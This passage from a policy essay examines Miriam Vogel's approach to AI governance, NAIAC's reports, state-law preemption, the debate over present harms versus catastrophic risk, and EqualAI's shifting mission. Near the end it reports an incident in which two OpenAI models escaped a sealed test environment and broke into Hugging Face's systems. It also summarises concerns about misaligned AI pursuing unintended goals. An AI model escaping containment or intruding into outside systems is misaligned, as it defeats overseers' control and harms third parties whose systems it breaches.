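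This would be a sensible way to give voluntary guidance some force. Agencies could require their AI suppliers to follow the framework, and Congress would not need to regulate the whole market. Vogel had made a related request in 2021, when she asked Congress to apply good practice to the AI it develops and buys for itself. Such a requirement would affect only companies that want to sell to the government, which leaves out most employers that screen job applicants.

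President Biden took a broader approach in Executive Order 14110, which he signed in October 2023. NAIAC declared its support for the order that November, as a committee position rather than a personal statement by its chair. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. Because a president can undo a predecessor's order in a day, the revocation is a good argument for Vogel's older strategy of asking Congress to act.

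### The enforcement objection

Brian Holland, a data science student at Georgetown, asked the Brookings panel how anyone would enforce AI rules "beyond just lawsuits and litigation," since some people will break whatever rules governments set. Townsend had compared basic knowledge of AI to knowing not to put a fork in an electrical socket. Holland observed that, unlike the socket rule, rules about AI don't enforce themselves.

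The moderator passed the question to Vogel as the lawyer on the panel. She called it a fair point and cited the recommendation in NAIAC's draft report that government give enforcement bodies enough resources and fill their leadership posts. She added that this was as much as the members had agreed on in their first year. In the Washington AI Network interview, she said the Justice Department needs money and experts to prosecute difficult cases but struggles to match industry pay.

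This is a good answer about existing law, because the ADA does little for the applicant with the speech impediment if the agency that receives her complaint has nobody who can test the software. But it fails for voluntary frameworks. Ignoring the NIST framework is legal, so even a well-funded agency can't penalise a company for doing so.

Vogel's remarks about the FTC suggest a partial way around this, although she does not spell it out. A company that publicly claims to follow a framework but doesn't may be deceiving its customers, and the FTC can act against deception. Publishing a commitment therefore makes it somewhat more enforceable. But that also gives a cautious company a reason to promise nothing, or only to "strive" and "aim", the kind of wording that Susan Gonzales mocked on the same panel.

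In a May 2026 interview, Chuck Todd said the car industry had fought seat belts until many people had died, and asked Vogel whether AI companies would do the same. She answered that companies needed to agree on best practices, and that poor returns on ungoverned AI were already pushing them in that direction. She also mentioned journalists, whose reporting has led companies to change harmful systems, and the growing number of lawsuits.

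Her own figures suggest that these pressures have been weak so far. She told Todd that a World Economic Forum report from early 2026 put the share of companies with strong governance frameworks below 1%. That share depends on how strictly "strong" is defined. But the NIST framework had been free to use for more than three years by then, and if voluntary adoption were going to be enough, more than 1% of companies should have had strong frameworks.

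Todd also asked what a first regulation should look like. Vogel said companies needed more certainty about what government expects of them, and that every agency had a role. When Todd suggested simple transparency, she called it a start but worried that people would click through notices as they do with cookie banners. She wanted companies to disclose where they use AI, what they have tested it for and, for a tool such as one that detects cancer, which patients its success rate applies to. These disclosures are close to the data labels of 2021, but she did not ask for a law to require them.

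### State laws and federal preemption

While Congress has hesitated, the states have been legislating. Baker Botts counts more than 1,000 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2025. Since then, the main federal argument has been over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than the federal rule, or a floor, which lets them go further. It could also block state laws without setting a federal rule in their place.

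A provision in the 2025 budget bill would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that specifically target AI (R Street Institute, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out that it supplied no federal replacement for those laws. The Senate rejected the provision by 99 votes to 1.

The Trump administration then tried other means. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to give it certain funds, a measure the privacy group EPIC criticised in *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025). An executive order in December 2025 instructed agencies to act against state AI laws. It also led to a proposal for Congress, which came out on March 20, 2026, according to Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers*. Other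 parts of the order stalled. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in June that the Commerce Department had still not published its evaluation of "onerous" state laws, so the Federal Communications Commission could not start work on a national disclosure standard.

Todd asked Vogel why an industry so concerned about governance was fighting state regulation. She said that, as a former general counsel, she sympathized with companies that must respond to a "patchwork of laws", and that she thought certainty, clarity and uniformity, both nationally and globally, were in everyone's interest. Todd then asked why Washington should override the states when Congress wasn't working. Vogel replied, "I can't speak to that," and turned to the Labor Department's efforts to teach people about AI.

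Vogel neither pushed back on federal preemption nor endorsed it, although according to the Chuck ToddCast's summary of the episode, she "pushes back" on it. A federal ceiling would bring uniformity, but states could also achieve it by copying one another's laws or agreeing to accept the same framework.

Neither Vogel nor EqualAI appears to have made a statement on the ten-year moratorium, the AI Action Plan, the Great American AI Act or the White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Her podcast, In AI We Trust?, devoted an episode to the Action Plan, but the episode's published notes give the opinions of the guest, Adam Thierer.

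The Great American AI Act is the most detailed attempt at a compromise. Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The law firm Goodwin explains in *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) that the draft would adopt nationally the states' emerging approach to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It would also override certain state laws on AI development for three years, but leave much of the patchwork in place.

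The state laws left in place may matter more to the companies Vogel advises than the ones blocked. A retailer, for example, doesn't develop frontier models, but its legal department worries about rules on how employers use AI in hiring. A ban on state laws about *developing* AI would probably leave most of those rules alone.

Some writers doubt that the patchwork of state laws is much of a problem. *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an opinion article in Fortune, argued in August that the fear "bears little resemblance to reality", because the states that have acted are increasingly setting a de facto national standard. Gabriel Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* argued that AI is too big and moves too fast for one governing body, and that states working in parallel will find ideas a single regulator would miss. He wants Congress to set minimum rules for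 risks such as threats to national security and let states go beyond them. The Carnegie Endowment also thought universal preemption unnecessary for now, though it favoured some first federal steps.

Vogel is right that differing state laws cost companies money, and smaller firms without large legal departments are hit hardest. That would be a stronger argument for preemption if Congress had a replacement ready. Until it does, overriding state laws would give companies uniformity mainly by removing rules, and the applicant whom the software misheard would be protected only by the ADA and whatever her employer did voluntarily.

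## Present harms and catastrophic risk

Vogel talks most about the harms AI already causes, when an employer, bank or hospital uses software that leads to somebody losing a job, being refused a loan or being misdiagnosed. Other people in AI policy worry more about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass harm. The most extreme form of this is existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Vogel agrees that future systems need safeguards, but she keeps returning to the systems in use today.

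### How bias spreads

In her 2021 testimony, Vogel said bias can enter at every stage of building AI because a team can only allow for what its members have experienced or can imagine, and old biases in the data reinforce their blind spots. The finished system then repeats the mistake at scale, and those responsible "may not even realize the harm they are causing".

Her main example was mortgages. She told the House task force that approval algorithms were reproducing the country's history of housing discrimination by using other data as proxies for race and class. In a segregated city, for example, an applicant's ZIP code conveys much of the same information as their race. If past lenders turned down people from certain neighbourhoods, software that learns from their decisions will tend to do the same, and checking that race is not among the inputs won't reveal the problem.

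Biased lending software can harm more people than a prejudiced loan officer can, because it applies the same rule at every branch of every lender that buys it. That uniformity also makes the software easier to correct, since a tester can run thousands of invented applications through it and one fix works everywhere. Vogel made a similar point when she called each stage of development an opportunity to find and remove bias.

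In her August 2023 interview for the Washington AI Network, Vogel said that AI tools for early cancer screening had reached success rates of 88% and higher, but that those rates were often based on patients who were mostly white men. A doctor who didn't know this might trust the tool and tell a patient outside that group that she was healthy when she had cancer.

As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose a developer tests a tool on 1,000 people with cancer, 900 of them white men. The tool detects 828 of the white men's cancers and 52 of the other 100. It detects 88% of the cancers overall, but misses nearly half of those in people who aren't white men. Publishing the rate for each group would reveal the gap, and would take the developer almost no extra work once it had the data. Present harms are not always the milder kind, since a missed cancer can kill.

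### Vogel on more powerful systems

That interview took place three months after leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Vogel said that much of the current enthusiasm and fear concerned large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and their more powerful successors. She didn't want people to forget the AI already in their daily lives, though she did not call the companies' voluntary commitments on those successors misguided.

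When the host asked about national security, Vogel said defence was the first area, other than healthcare, that came to mind when she thought about AI's highest risks and opportunities. She wanted to know who builds and tests an automated weapon, and at what point a human can still step in. She also mentioned a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering, which could have had huge consequences if his troops had believed it. Armies already use AI, and a failure could kill many people at once, so defence is hard to classify as either a present harm or a future catastrophe.

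### What the committee published

NAIAC issued at least four documents on these subjects while Vogel was chair. They give the committee's position, not her personal views.

In a two-sentence *Statement* (October 2023), NAIAC's members wrote that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" and should not crowd out consideration of AI's benefits. They did not deny that existential risk was real or claim that talk of it had drawn attention away from anything.

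The same month, NAIAC's *Findings* (2023) gave catastrophic risk more room. A working group based them on a public hearing with experts that August. It listed four dangers:

- AI that acts in ways its developers don't fully understand as its abilities grow
- damage to democracy
- threats to national security, including cyberattacks and bioweapons
- manipulation and polarisation through social media

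The group noted that many of these were familiar problems "taken to their extreme", and that experts disagreed about how likely the long-term risks were and whether any was existential. It also passed on experts' suggestions that go well beyond AI hygiene, including licences for certain systems, "kill switches" and classified research into accidental loss of control.

NAIAC's *Recommendations* (2023), also from October, dealt with generative AI "away from the frontier", meaning models less advanced than the newest but often easier to obtain. The committee wanted the administration to encourage companies to extend their voluntary commitments to these models. It also wanted NIST to work with universities, civil society and industry to develop tests for open-source ones.

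Such tests are difficult because anyone can modify an open-source model, so there is no fixed version to test. The companies with the most testing experience also face legal and technical obstacles to working on these models. The committee's concerns included the risk that a model might help someone make a chemical weapon. An older, cheaper model could therefore contribute to a catastrophe, and the newest model can also cause present harms, such as misjudging a résumé. The members took no position on how likely AI itself was to threaten humanity.

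The committee's most detailed treatment came in May 2024, after two expert panels that March. NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) urged the new US AI Safety Institute at NIST to define safety broadly. The committee's definition covers simple and advanced systems, near-term and long-term risks, and discrimination as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. One of its examples, a self-driving car that doesn't recognise a pedestrian with darker skin, is both biased and unsafe.

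The members also argued that AI can be unsafe without making any technical error. A language model that writes a convincing phishing email for a criminal is working properly. Testing the model alone can't establish that it is safe, because safety also depends on who uses it and where. Yet the committee cited research in which 86% of evaluations of generative AI focused on what the system could do rather than how people interact with it or how it affects society.

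That figure supports Vogel's complaint that nobody has checked whom a system works for. It doesn't show that testers were spending their time on catastrophic risk, because a capability test can measure anything from arithmetic to knowledge of chemistry.

The committee wrote that the evidence on catastrophic risk was "for now, largely speculative". In a footnote, it credited this judgement to only two of its fifteen invited speakers, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown. The other speakers included staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The committee still asked for substantial funding to measure AI's risks, and noted that safety research made up only 2% of AI research worldwide.

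The document lists Vogel as committee chair but not among its six named contributors. A quorum of the committee approved the text. It is fair to say that a committee she led called the evidence largely speculative, but not to attribute the wording to her.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In its October 2023 statement, the committee warned against letting one subject crowd out another. Others said this was already happening. The 2024 paper *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that extreme risks are possible, but that there are more urgent harms to address first, especially when researchers have limited resources.

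*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether the claim holds for the public. Its three online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024, had 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be. If reading about existential threats distracts people from immediate harms, the first group should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

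The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

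*Not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. Only the 0.42-point fall in Study 2 looks like distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger Study 3 (4,800 participants to Study 2's 3,000), though a small effect remains possible. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

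However, a survey respondent can rate every risk ten out of ten, while a congressional committee with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted.

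The evidence from 2023 is mixed on whether governments' concern about catastrophe crowded out attention to present harms. President Biden's executive order that October covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with catastrophe. The companies' voluntary commitments are perhaps the best example of crowding out, since they left out systems already in use. But nobody has shown that the companies would have promised more about hiring software without the debate about extinction.

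Talking about present harms may even help people whose main fear is catastrophe win support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, Vogel's stories about jobs and loans could build support for regulating AI in general, including frontier models, which she discusses less.

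### The case for putting catastrophe first

NAIAC also heard from people who thought it should have different priorities. Thomas Larsen, who ran an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, wrote to the committee in October 2023, the month of its statement. Larsen (2023) saw a significant chance that AI would seriously threaten national security within three to ten years. The computing power used to train advanced systems was growing by a factor of about 4.2 a year, enough to multiply it roughly 1,300 times in five years. AI was also starting to automate parts of AI research, which could speed up progress further. Larsen conceded that past forecasts had erred in both directions, but thought it unwise to be very confident that smarter-than-human AI was far away.

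Larsen warned that people might use AI to develop biological weapons or attack infrastructure, or that the AI might be "misaligned", pursuing objectives its designers never intended. He wanted a register of advanced chips, international cooperation, and a federal office that would license frontier models before companies built or released them and could pause dangerous projects in an emergency. He argued that voluntary standards would not be enough because companies profit from building bigger systems even when the risks are severe.

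Much of Vogel's approach depends on learning from failure. An audit finds a bias, the company repairs the software, and a court may compensate the people it harmed. This approach is tolerable for a hiring tool, although applicants the tool wrongly rejected may never get those jobs. It doesn't work for an irreversible accident, so Larsen wanted the check to come first. But the licence he proposed would not help the mortgage applicant, whose lender probably doesn't use a frontier model. Adam Thierer also fears that this kind of rule would slow American companies down.

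Both problems, though, can involve systems that pick up goals their makers didn't choose and may not notice. Software that learns to treat a ZIP code as a stand-in for race has done this, and Larsen feared something similar from far more capable systems. Methods for finding out what a model has learned could help with both problems, which is a good reason for the committee's broad definition of safety.

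### Is the evidence still speculative?

The committee's "for now" was a sensible qualification, because the evidence has changed a lot since May 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed environment during an internal cybersecurity test. The models reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Riemer and Peter's *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026).

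It is therefore no longer fair to call the evidence that AI can get out of a test environment and break into real computer systems "largely speculative". The phrase is still reasonable for extinction, since the break-in did not cause mass harm and was a long way from a permanent loss of human control. Riemer and Peter themselves reject the claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the world is already in "the singularity", a supposed point at which AI progress becomes explosive.

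The incident also matters for AI hygiene. Vogel's usual question, "For whom could this fail?", suits systems that score or diagnose people. A company that runs AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, also has to ask which passwords, files and networks the agents can reach. The five steps could include that question, but a company that thought only about bias would probably miss it.

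In February 2026, Vogel and a co-host of her podcast, In AI We Trust?, interviewed John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, about subjects that included AI agents and the role of frontier AI companies. The episode notes summarise Bailey's optimistic views but do not give Vogel's. Other episodes that spring covered training for workers, education, and the effects of chatbots and AI toys on children. Damage to children's mental health is also a present harm, though a different one from the discrimination that Vogel described to Congress in 2021.

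### From reducing bias to enabling adoption

EqualAI has also changed how it describes its purpose. Robert LoCascio, the founder of the software company LivePerson, launched it in June 2018 at a festival in Cannes. LivePerson's *Business Leaders Call For New Ethical Standards Within AI* (2018) described EqualAI's focus as "correcting and preventing gender bias". Two years later, EqualAI (2020) was working on unconscious bias of every kind and asked companies to sign a pledge to go beyond statements of support for Black Lives Matter. In March 2023, LivePerson's *EqualAI shares Algorithmic Impact Assessment Tool, additional resources for business leaders* (2023) still described EqualAI's purpose as reducing unconscious bias.

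Vogel was already using the broader word "harms" alongside "bias" in 2021, when she told Congress that lawyers should help companies reduce "both harms and liabilities". The word therefore does not seem to mark a separate stage.

By January 2025, EqualAI's description of itself no longer mentioned bias. In a press release about AI literacy, EqualAI (2025) said that it helped organisations set up governance frameworks that "foster innovation and enable responsible AI adoption". The description on the website of its podcast, In AI We Trust?, refers to building trust through governance and literacy and doesn't mention bias either. EqualAI's 2024 tax filing, as copied by the nonprofit database Siviq, gives its mission as promoting "the common interest of companies that create or use artificial intelligence systems", which could also be the mission of a trade association.

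One explanation for the change is that the subject has grown. Companies that use generative AI now have to worry about invented facts and leaked secrets as well as discrimination. Vogel's book treats bias as one of nine areas of risk, so a description that mentioned only bias would be out of date.

Politics may have influenced the change in wording. The press release came out eight days after President Trump returned to office, when a nonprofit might have expected "adoption" to be more welcome in Washington than "bias". But the wording could have changed at any time in the 22 months after March 2023, including well before the election.

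Money is another possible explanation. Corporate members from the tech industry support EqualAI, according to LivePerson's *Business leaders commemorate anniversary of EqualAI and its new leadership role* (2022), and Siviq lists its 2024 spending as $823,431 against revenue of $542,701. An organisation in that position has reason to describe its work in terms that companies like. But EqualAI already had corporate members in 2022, when it still talked about bias.

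The change may also be smaller than it looks. Vogel told Congress in 2021 that EqualAI was "AI net-positive", so its enthusiasm for the technology is not new. In 2023, and again in her May 2026 interview with Chuck Todd, she asked companies to say which patients a cancer tool works for.

The new wording does make it harder to hold EqualAI to its original purpose. If an organisation promises to reduce bias, outsiders can judge it by whether bias falls. Higher adoption would not show this, because adoption can rise while mortgage software keeps turning down people from the same neighbourhoods.
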